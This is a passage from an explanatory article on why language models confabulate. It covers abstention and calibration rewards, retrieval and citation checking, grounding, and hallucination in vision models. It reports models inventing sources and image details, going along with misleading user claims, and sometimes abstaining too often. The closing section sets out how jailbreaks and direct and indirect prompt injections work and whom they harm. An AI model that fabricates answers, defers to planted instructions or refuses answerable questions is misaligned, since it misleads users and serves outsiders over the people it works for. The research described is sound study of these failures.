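| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | about 30% → 20% | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For Gemini 3 Pro, the check removed about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions but also lost 10 right ones. With the stated penalty, the check looks worthwhile because the score rises from 0.46 to 0.55. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, because accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.61.

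The check helped even when the researchers subtracted a point for each wrong answer without telling the model, raising Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Telling the model about the penalty has a separate benefit, because the model can then adjust its behaviour. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was hidden and 0.18 when it was stated.

The models adjusted far too little when penalties were higher. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

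Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A model that performs well under open rubrics might still guess when a user asks a question without stating this, and ordinary tests are closer to that situation. The ideal assistant would infer the stakes, since a wrong load limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong acronym. Sorting every response into right, wrong or abstained also leaves no place for a useful hedge such as "I would guess".

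### Rewarding abstention

Wei and colleagues trained the same model with different rewards, a comparison missing from the benchmark results. Their method, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a right-or-wrong reward that also gives −1 for abstaining.

In both cases, the model writes several responses to each question, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose that one response abstains and the other is wrong. Under the right-or-wrong reward, both receive −1, so training favors neither. Under TruthRL, the abstention receives 0 and the wrong answer −1, for an average of −0.5, so training makes abstention more likely. Now suppose that one response is right and three abstain. Under TruthRL, the abstentions fall below the average of 0.25, so training makes them less likely. TruthRL's reward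 therefore encourages abstention on questions the model never gets right and discourages it on questions the model sometimes gets right.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with relevant documents in the input.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
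| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Some of the wrong answers in this test may be misreadings of the documents. In a version without documents, the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered 57.2% of questions wrongly, compared with 16.3% for the model trained with TruthRL. The starting model and the questions were the same, so the reward caused the difference. This is good evidence that post-training rewards affect how often a model confabulates, though it comes from small models. Current commercial models also differ widely in how often they confabulate, as the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard shows, but they differ in many ways other than their rewards.

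TruthRL makes models abstain on some questions they could have answered correctly. When given documents, models trained with it gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers on CRAG than models trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The gap averaged 7.8 points over four sets of questions and was widest on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. TruthRL lowered right answers there from 26.1% to 15.0% and wrong ones from 73.7% to 15.9%.

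A developer can adjust this trade-off by changing the reward for abstaining. With rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. As the reward rose, wrong answers on CRAG fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%, while abstentions increased from 15.4% to 24.0% and then 33.7%. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is best, but they judge by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which also counts an abstention as zero. A hospital might reasonably prefer the more cautious setting of +0.5.

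*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without severe losses in accuracy, particularly in larger models. *KARL* (2026) argues that models trained with TruthRL and similar methods still abstain too often and become less useful.

Training can also get stuck if the model abstains in every response to a question, because all the rewards are then equal and the procedure has no better response to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) is about collapse in training that penalises errors, and how to repair it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes a safeguard for models that search for information. The basic reward for abstaining is one minus the model's estimated chance of success, so it is 0.9 on a question with a 10%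 chance of success and 0.2 on one with an 80% chance. The training program then lowers this reward if the model abstains too often overall and raises it if the model abstains too rarely.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to let the model answer every question but train it to state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

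reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one loses 0.81 at 90% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

This is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of success. Its value is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

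Some measures of forecasts lack the second property. If the reward used the logarithmic loss from pretraining instead of the squared term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. The model would earn more, 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, after removing some of the necessary paragraphs. With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, 63.0% of its answers were right, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.37 on average, about as much as if it had always claimed to be certain. RLCR cut this calibration error to 0.03, with 62.1% of answers right.

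On six other sets of questions, calibration error averaged 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 after RLCR. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, as it did for GPT-4. RLCR's improvement carried over only partly to new subjects.

Even with good calibration, a user still can't be sure which answers to trust. After RLCR, the model's confidence figures scored 0.69 for ranking right answers above wrong ones, which is useful but well short of a perfect 1. The model also still gives false answers, now with a warning attached. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could be wrong every time and have no calibration error if it gave each answer 0% confidence. To prevent confabulation, a developer would have to withhold answers below some level of confidence, which again means choosing a threshold.

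Several papers develop the method. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds that after confidence training, a model's stated confidence in its wrong answers is much lower, and its reasoning is no less accurate. Measurements inside the network suggest that a signal of uncertainty was already present after pretraining and that the new training made the model better at putting it into words. This agrees with what Ferrando and colleagues found for familiar names. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

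*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model so that the agreement among its repeated answers matches how often they are right. It does not use stated confidence, because a model may give different confidence figures in responses that contain the same answer. A user would have to ask the same question several times to find out how far to trust the reply.

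## Retrieval: answering from documents found at the time of the question

A model that never learned when a bridge opened can still give the right year if its input contains a page about the bridge. When a question arrives, a retrieval program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. Chatbots that search the web and assistants that answer from a company's manuals work this way.

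Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) gave the method its usual name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a search component to a model that writes free text and trained the two together.

### From a question to a cited answer

A basic system has five steps:

1. **Splitting.** Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million pieces of 100 words each. A careless cut can separate "It opened in 1931" from the heading that names the bridge.
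2. **Turning text into vectors.** A neural network converts each passage into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train this network on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that matching texts get similar vectors.
3. **Ranking.** The program converts the question into a vector too and scores each passage against it. A common score is the dot product: multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results.
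4. **Inserting.** The program copies the highest-scoring passages into the model's input, usually with an instruction to answer from them.
5. **Answering.** The model writes a reply and marks which passage each statement comes from. It produces these citations token by token, like the rest of the reply, so nothing in the procedure guarantees that they are correct.

In a simplified example of ranking with two numbers per vector, the question "When did the bridge open?" has the vector (0.8, 0.6).

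| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The bridge reopened in May 1974 after repairs." | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| "The first lorries crossed in June 1931." | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.80 |
| "Anglers need a permit to fish here." | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

The passage with the answer comes second because its wording has less in common with the question. A system that inserted only the top passage would give the model the wrong year. Many systems therefore match keywords as well, or use a slower model to reorder the best few dozen passages.

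Lewis and colleagues reduced the risk by combining the answers that different passages support:

p(answer | question) = Σ p(passage | question) × p(answer | question, passage)

The sum runs over the retrieved passages. Suppose the search component gives the repair passage a probability of 0.6 and the lorry passage 0.4. From the repair passage, the model gives 1974 a probability of 0.5 and 1931 a probability of 0.1. From the lorry passage, it gives 1974 only 0.02 and 1931 0.9. The total is 0.42 for 1931 and about 0.31 for 1974, so the right year, 1931, gets the higher probability even though the search ranked the lorry passage second. Most current systems skip this calculation and put all the passages into one prompt, which leaves the weighing to the model.

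The 2020 system also searched only once, using the user's question. Many assistants now work as agents. The model writes its own search query, reads the results, opens a page, and searches again if it hasn't found the answer. It can look up who designed the bridge and then where that engineer was born. The model decides when to stop, so it may rely on a page that doesn't answer the question. Any page it opens may also contain hostile commands.

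### What retrieval fixes

Lewis and colleagues tested whether their system's answers depended on the documents by swapping its copy of Wikipedia between a 2016 version and a 2018 version. They asked about 82 posts, such as head of state, whose holders had changed between those years. With the copy from the matching year, the system named about 70% of the leaders correctly. With the 2018 copy it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders, and with the 2016 copy only 4% of the 2018 leaders. They had not retrained the model, so updating its knowledge required only new documents.

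Retrieval therefore addresses missing knowledge, which is the cause behind the singleton rate. A date that appears on only one web page is hard to learn in pretraining, but a search engine can find that page. In the experiment on stated penalties, GPT-5 answered 49% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 95.1% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 with web search. The two versions differ, but reasoning alone is unlikely to supply so many obscure facts.

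Retrieval reduces error rates by fewer percentage points where models already do well. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of long answers, the reasoning version of GPT-5 had an error rate of 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it on FActScore, which asks for biographies. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also describes a substantial advantage for search over memory in Google's FACTS tests.

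A model that uses retrieval can still guess when the passages it finds don't contain the answer. It chooses words by their probability given everything in its input, and the most probable continuation may still be wrong, such as an incorrect year. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong marking rewards a guess after a failed search just as it does without a search. Unless the developer has trained the model to abstain, it can confabulate an answer after a failed search and attach a reference to it.

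### When the passages lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (2024), a paper by Google researchers, defines passages as sufficient if they contain everything needed for a definite answer to the question. The passage about the bridge's repairs is relevant but not sufficient. A language model can judge sufficiency from the question and the passages, without an answer key, so a developer can use this test on live questions.

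The researchers then compared how often models answered correctly, answered wrongly or abstained. Gemma, Google's open-weight model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no passages and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient ones. Questions on which a search fails may be harder than average, which could account for some of the difference. But passages on the right topic may also make a model less likely to abstain, as half-familiar names did in Anthropic's experiment, which did not involve retrieved text.

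Larger commercial models from 2024 did well when the retrieved passages contained enough information to answer the question, but otherwise they often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. To reduce these errors, the researchers combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own confidence and withheld answers that looked doubtful. Among the questions the models still answered, this raised the share of right answers by 2–10%.

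More recent models still have the problem, but a single instruction greatly reduces it. In September 2026 Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* reported a test of 16 models on pairs of web pages that differed by one row. For example, one page gave a product's current price and its twin gave only the old one, as "Was $493.00". The models filled in 70.7% of the missing fields without an instruction to leave them blank and not to guess, and 20.2% with it. The instruction reduced GPT-6 Luna's invented values on 36 pages from 25 to five, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 14 to one.

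Earn an Honest Dollar, which runs a marketplace for AI agents, tested each model only once, on pages designed to induce errors. The ranking of the models is therefore unreliable, but the instruction helped all 16. Some of these errors are closer to misreading than to confabulation, since $493.00 was on the page.

Giving a model more text does not prevent confabulation either. Dilmegani tested this in *HALC-Bench* by asking models about a figure that did not appear in a long document. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence for the figure 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% of the time. Inventing evidence in nearly one in five such cases makes a model a poor choice for reading company accounts.

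### Misread passages and stubborn memories

Even when the search finds a sufficient passage, the model may misreport it. Court opinions often set out the losing side's argument at length before rejecting it, and a model may present that argument as the court's decision. Testers can isolate this failure by supplying the passage themselves, which rules out a bad search. Vectara, a company that sells search software, has tested models this way since 2023 on a public leaderboard. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes how the company first used a small model to detect unsupported statements, and later a language model that grades each reply using errors that people had marked. The newer leaderboard covers summaries, answers to questions, and prose written from tables of data.

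A model may also read the passage correctly but answer from memory instead. Suppose a country has elected a new prime minister since the model's training ended. The retrieved article names her, but the model has seen her predecessor's name beside that title thousands of times and writes his. The same conflict between input and training made GPT-4 write "changed" instead of "chanted" in the cipher test.

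Developers can't solve this by making a model trust every document. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, gave six models passages with altered facts, such as a wrong drug dose. When a model had the right answer in memory, it adopted the wrong one from the passage more than 60% of the time. Models were less likely to do so when the altered value was far from the truth, and more likely when they had been unsure of their own answer. This is sensible in general, but it means a model may accept a plausible misprint or ignore real news that is surprising.

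### The legal research tools of 2024

Lawyers were among the first professionals to buy retrieval products in large numbers, partly because courts had begun to punish lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, and its competitors made similar claims. Magesh, Surani and four colleagues tested those claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They preregistered their plan and asked three products and GPT-4, which had no legal database, more than 200 questions. Some came from bar exams, some concerned law that had recently changed, and others contained a false premise.

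A response counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%, compared with 43% for GPT-4. Ask Practical Law AI, from Westlaw's owner Thomson Reuters, also had a rate of 17%, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions. Lexis+ AI was much more useful at the same hallucination rate because it answered 65% of the questions accurately.

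The mistakes came from different steps. Lexis+ AI presented the "undue burden" test for abortion laws as current, although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. A search can easily return the old test, because decades of opinions discuss it in wording that closely matches the question. Westlaw's tool cited the federal bankruptcy rules for a statement they do not contain. Justice Ginsburg joined the majority in the decision legalising same-sex marriage, but when asked why she had dissented, Ask Practical Law AI accepted the premise and supplied further false details.

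These rates are historical, since the companies have had more than two years to replace the underlying models. The study still disproves the claim that retrieval by itself eliminates the problem. Comparing the products with GPT-4 gives only a rough idea of how much retrieval helped, because the products may also have used different models and instructions.

### Checking whether a citation supports a claim

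Readers have little reason to doubt a sentence that cites a real source, and most won't open the source. Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to check such sources at scale. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from the 2024 study of legal tools, so HalluHard partly reruns that study's questions on general assistants instead of legal products.

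Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources. To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations from each subject other than programming and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model.

The checker is itself a retrieval system. A language model picks out a claim and its citation and plans a web search. Each search returns five candidates, from which the checker typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF. It cuts their text into blocks, ranks the blocks by their vectors and keeps about 1,500 words. If that isn't enough to settle the claim, the model rewrites the query and searches again, up to five times. It then checks whether the source is real and correctly described, and whether its text supports the claim.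 The checker counts a claim that fails either test as a hallucination.

In an example from Fan and colleagues, a model stated that the SimpleQA question set covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, with the right authors and year. But the paper requires answers that do not change over time. SAFE, an older checker from Google, reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays, which may not include such a detail.

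To test the checker, two postgraduates spent about ten hours judging some 120 claims about research papers. They agreed 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The checker matched their agreed verdicts 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. About one verdict in eight is therefore open to dispute, which is enough to matter when two models are three points apart, though it matters little when the gap is 30 points.

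### Real sources, unsupported claims

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without search, and search lowered the average hallucination rate of both. The rates in this table are percentages of claims, except for programming, where they are percentages of whole replies.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 Thinking, without → with search | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 → 35.6 | 44.8 → 33.0 |
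| Research | 75.3 → 52.6 | 84.0 → 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 → 48.8 | 85.6 → 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 → 15.8 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 → 38.2 | 60.0 → 30.2 |

GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law with search, and Claude did slightly worse on programming. The legal rates can't be compared with the 17% and 33% for the 2024 products, because those were shares of responses, whereas these are shares of claims. If a third of claims are unsupported, far more than a third of answers will contain at least one.

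For research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference was wrong. Subtracting this rate from the total gives the share of claims that cited a real source that did not support them.

| Model, research questions | Wrong or invented source | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28% | about 47% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6% | about 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | about 45% |
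| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7% | about 23% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the invented sources but hardly changed the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't support them. A user who checked only that each paper existed would have caught about one in eight of GPT-5.2's remaining failures. Claude improved on both counts, perhaps because it cited more encyclopaedias while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, although the checker could. Part of the failure therefore comes from the tools, which a developer can fix without changing the model.

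Fan and colleagues suggest that the division reflects what is on the web. Titles of papers appear on many pages, while the details of an experiment may appear only in the paper's full text. So a model can easily recall or find the title and then guess the contents.

HalluHard's rates overstate how often the models say something false, because a true statement counts as a hallucination if it has the wrong citation or goes beyond its source. The questions are also deliberately difficult, and half of the research papers have between 5 and 30 citations. These points help explain why GPT-5's error rate with browsing was 1.0% on biographies, while the newer GPT-5.2 failed on more than half of its claims about research. Both models are now at least a year old, and their successors may do better.

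Longer conversations made the problem worse in the three subjects that required citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later ones, because a model's earlier replies are part of its input. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because users' requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

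In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models tended to abstain when asked about artworks and papers that Fan and colleagues had made up, but they often answered wrongly about real ones that were obscure. As with Karpathy's papers, models seem more likely to answer wrongly about something that appears rarely in the training text than about something that doesn't appear at all. An agent that decides for itself whether to search may therefore skip the search on the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

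## Grounding in perception, tools and tests

Retrieval gives a model more text, but some critics think relying on text is itself the problem. They say a model that has only read about bridges lacks grounding, because it can't correct its errors by checking them against a real bridge.

"Grounding" has at least three meanings. When a company advertises "grounded" answers, it usually means that a cited source supports them. Philosophers mean a connection between words and things, such as the one between "Paris" and the city. Engineers may mean that a model acts and observes the result, for example by running a program it has written. One kind of grounding doesn't guarantee another. A model can quote a page accurately without testing anything, and a robot can tighten its grip on a slipping cup without consulting a source. The argument that training on text is the root fault concerns the connection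 between words and things.

### The dictionary and the octopus

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer program could have meanings of their own, rather than only those that people read into them. He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more unknown words. An adult who already spoke another language might eventually work out the meanings, but Harnad thought this impossible for anyone learning a first language. He proposed connecting basic words to the senses. A system would learn to recognize horses by the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys, attach the word "horse" to what it recognized, and describe other things by combining such basic words.

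Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the symbol grounding problem to language models. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat over an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it learns to predict how one islander will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and replies to one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but when she describes her new coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat something that once followed similar messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it has no useful answer.

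The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language, which Bender and Koller take to be what speakers intend to communicate.
2. Text contains only the expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it, however many examples they have.

It follows that a system trained only to predict text can't learn meaning. Blaming confabulation on this requires a fourth premise, that a system that hasn't learned meaning can't keep to the truth. Bender and Koller, who are writing about understanding, don't argue for that premise. They also warn against confusing what speakers intend to communicate with the facts, since speakers can be mistaken or deceitful.

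### Reference without experience

Later language models have done better than the octopus story predicted. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) observe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that later models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. This doesn't refute the third premise, because the web contains far more text about catapults than two islanders would produce. But the argument also covers fewer systems than it once did, because Bender and Koller limit it to models trained only on predicting text, which excludes assistants trained with rewards or images. They also concede that a collection of computer code may include tests pairing inputs with expected outputs, which would give partial grounding to a model able to interpret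 them.

Other philosophers deny that a word must be grounded in experience to refer to something. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. According to that sentence, Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, but it was actually Gödel who did. If Luke texts the sentence to a friend, he still says something about Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other people's use to Peano himself. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, their pattern would not refer to anyone.

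A language model trained on Luke's sentence receives a word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen think this may be enough for the model's output to refer, though they leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers in the required sense. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) extends a similar argument to simple models that choose each word based on the few before it, arguing that these too can copy a name from their data and inherit its reference.

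Coelho Mollo and Millière set stricter conditions, under which a model's internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and training selected it for doing so. A model trained on text can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because others have told them about it, and training text provides a similar chain of testimony. For the second condition, they rely mainly on post-training. When developers reward factual accuracy, success depends on how the world is, and training preserves the internal states that contribute to that success. In a later blog post, they suggest more tentatively that text prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the pieces helps a model predict the next move. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees with them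 about which kind of grounding matters but maintains that the problem is unsolved.

Even if they are right, a model whose words refer to things can still invent facts. Luke's sentence refers to Peano and is still false. DeepSeek's three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday count as errors about Kalai only because the name refers to him. Experience of the world doesn't prevent confabulation either, since Korsakoff's patients had decades of it and still described walks they had not taken. A missing connection between words and things is therefore probably not the root cause of confabulation.

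Richer training data could still help by supplying more information. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. That model would probably learn much more about how objects behave than a text model does. But if a recording broke off just before a stranger mentioned her birthday, the model would still have to make up a plausible date.

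### Seeing things that are not there

Vision-language models allow a partial test of whether perception reduces confabulation. They convert an image into vectors that the network can process together with those for text. If lack of sight were the main cause of confabulation, these models should at least be reliable about the images they receive.

Models that describe images often mention things that an image doesn't contain or deny things that it does, an error that researchers call object hallucination. One measure, CHAIR, counts the objects in a model's captions that are absent from the image. If a caption lists a table, a cup, a spoon and a cat, and the image has no spoon, a quarter of the listed objects are invented. Another measure, POPE, uses yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present.

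Post-training can lower the rate of object hallucination considerably. Preference tuning on progressively harder examples cut the rate for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a small open-weight model, from 26.5% to 11.7% on the Object HalBench test, according to *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025). The rate for a newer LLaVA model fell from 6.8% to 4.4%.

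In *DO-Bench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of poor visual perception from those of the prompt's wording. Each of their 124 computer-generated scenes contains one out-of-place object and lacks one that a viewer would expect. A kitchen might have a trombone but no kettle. The researchers asked whether each object was there, first neutrally and then after a sentence favouring the wrong answer, such as "I am certain there is no trombone in the image." They also cropped the images around the out-of-place objects to make those objects easier to recognise.

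The last column of this table is a score for resisting misleading sentences, where 100 means no errors at any level of pressure.

| Model | "Yes" answers that were right | Present objects recognised | Recognised in cropped images | Resistance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.5% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.6% | 80.5% | 87.5% | 84.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.2% | 82.0% | 88.7% | 81.5 |
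| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 40.9% | 43.2% | 89.1% | 8.4 |

InstructBLIP, an older open-weight model, recognised most objects in the cropped images but almost always went along with the misleading sentences. These errors are closer to agreeing with the user than to confabulation. GPT-5.2 rarely reported an absent object, but it missed about one in five of the objects that were present. Gemini missed far fewer, but nearly one in ten of its "yes" answers was false. The scenes are deliberately odd, so these error rates would probably be lower for everyday photographs. However, Wang and colleagues found the same general pattern in a small set based on real images.

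The next-token objective may help explain why a model can give more weight to words than to an image. Suppose a model is learning to predict the caption "He rides the wave on a red surfboard", and seeing the picture raises the probability of "surfboard" from 0.90 to 0.95 and that of "red" from 0.10 to 0.80. The loss falls by 2.08 for "red" but by only 0.05 for "surfboard", because the earlier words already make "surfboard" likely. Training on many words like "surfboard" does little to teach the model to use the image.

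*Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) tests a remedy that computes the training loss only on tokens selected by how much information the image adds. LLaVA-1.5 then attended more to images, and it handled misleading text better than it did with methods that intervene only when the model answers.

### Images that nobody supplied

Image training has also led models to confabulate in a new way, by describing images they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (*Mirage*, 2026) asked models 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture was visible, without attaching any images. The models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind testers commonly use, most of them did so 90–100% of the time.

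Invented diagnoses could be dangerous in a clinic. When researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose non-existent scans, heart traces and skin photographs, its answers often included urgent conditions such as heart attack and melanoma. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, a model might diagnose cancer instead of asking for the picture again.

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models standard image tests with the images removed, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. On a microscopy test, GPT-5.1 answered 44% of the questions correctly without images and 61.5% with them. Some of the correct answers without images were luck, since random guessing among five options would score 20%, and the 70–80% figure includes such lucky guesses. Clues in the wording and leaked test questions may account for much of the remaining accuracy without images.

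Another experiment shows how strong such clues can be. The researchers trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it outscored much larger vision models and, on average, radiologists. High scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that a model uses the images.

Asadi and colleagues suspect that training causes the problem because it rewards correct next tokens whether or not the model used the image to predict them. They haven't tested this explanation directly, and the models they studied date from 2025, so newer ones may notice missing images more often. The experiments also don't compare otherwise identical models trained with and without images on ordinary factual questions. They show that vision can supply facts about a particular picture and also create new errors, but they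 don't show whether it reduces confabulation elsewhere.

### Running code, checking proofs and reading instruments

A model that can run a test gets a result that doesn't depend on how plausible its text sounds. Suppose a user asks for a program that identifies leap years. The model writes one that accepts any year divisible by four and claims that this covers every case. The claim sounds plausible, and the program gives the right answers for 2023 and 2024.

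A test for 1900 exposes the mistake. The program reports a leap year, but 1900 was not one, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The testing software returns the mismatch to the model, which can add the missing rule and run the program again. Someone reading the explanation could easily have missed the error. But the test caught it only because somebody thought to include 1900. A model that writes its own tests may overlook the same case in both the program and the tests.

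A proof checker, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on a choice of examples, and a model can't get past a gap by writing "clearly". The model can still prove the wrong statement. If asked to prove that a program sorts lists, it might prove only that the output is always in ascending order, which is also true of a program that returns an empty list every time.

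Sensors can give a model facts that may not exist in any text, such as the temperature of a particular freezer this morning. Without a sensor, a model might say −18 °C, the usual recommendation, when the freezer is actually at −9 °C. But the model receives a sensor reading as input, like text, and may misread it or invent one if the sensor returns nothing. Ordinary software can prevent invented readings from being used by stopping the process when the sensor returns nothing.

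A similar safeguard can detect when a model is ignoring an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, because a single answer doesn't show whether the model used it. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for heart images that makes such comparisons before it answers. They report that it cut the rate of invented images to zero while preserving diagnostic accuracy. Even when the comparison shows that an image affected the answer, the model may have misinterpreted it.

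Developers can also train a model on the results of its actions, as they do when they reward code that passes its tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of movement together. Training can then select internal states because they help an action succeed. A language model that only sends commands to a separate robot controller doesn't get this training.

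None of these methods can supply a stranger's birthday. A date checker would reject 30 February, and the corrected leap-year program would reject 29 February 1900, but any date that exists would pass. The model can't run an experiment to find the right date, and querying it again only produces another guess. Unless it has access to a record or to someone who knows the date, it should abstain.

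## Adversarial prompts, and why models obey text they are only meant to read

A model that can search the web or open files can find facts it never learned, but the people who write the web pages and files it reads can also address it. Some of them write adversarial prompts to make it act against its user or developer. These prompts differ in who writes them, whom they harm, and whose rules they make the model break.

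### Five kinds of misleading input

In a jailbreak, a user tries to get the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. The user wants the answer, so any harm falls mainly on other people.

A direct prompt injection also comes from the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term for a user's attempts to override higher-priority instructions from the system or the developer. For example, a shop may tell its assistant never to offer discounts, and a customer may try to talk the assistant into one. The discount would cost the shop money, though it would not be dangerous.

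In an indirect prompt injection, someone outside the conversation places instructions in material the model will read, such as the hotel page with the faint instruction. The user is usually the victim and may never notice, because most people read an assistant's final answer and not the pages it opened.

A machine-optimised string is text that a program generates by searching for whatever makes an unwanted response more likely. It may look like gibberish to a person. The term describes only how the text was produced, so attackers can use these strings in either a jailbreak or an injection.

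A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a question, as when testers asked a legal research tool why Justice Ginsburg had dissented from a decision she joined. Most people who ask such questions have made an honest mistake, and their questions aren't adversarial, even if the model confabulates an answer. A question with a false premise is adversarial when somebody includes the falsehood to mislead the model.

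| Input | Who writes it | Who is usually harmed | Whose rule the model breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | Other people | The model developer's |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The company running the product | That company's |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | The user | The user's |
| Machine-optimised string | An attacker's program | Depends on its use | Depends on its use |
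| False premise | Usually the user, by mistake | The user | Nobody's, beyond the general duty to be accurate |

Researchers define these terms differently. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* counts any text that takes on the authority of a higher-ranked role as prompt injection, so its definition includes some jailbreaks.

### A polite request

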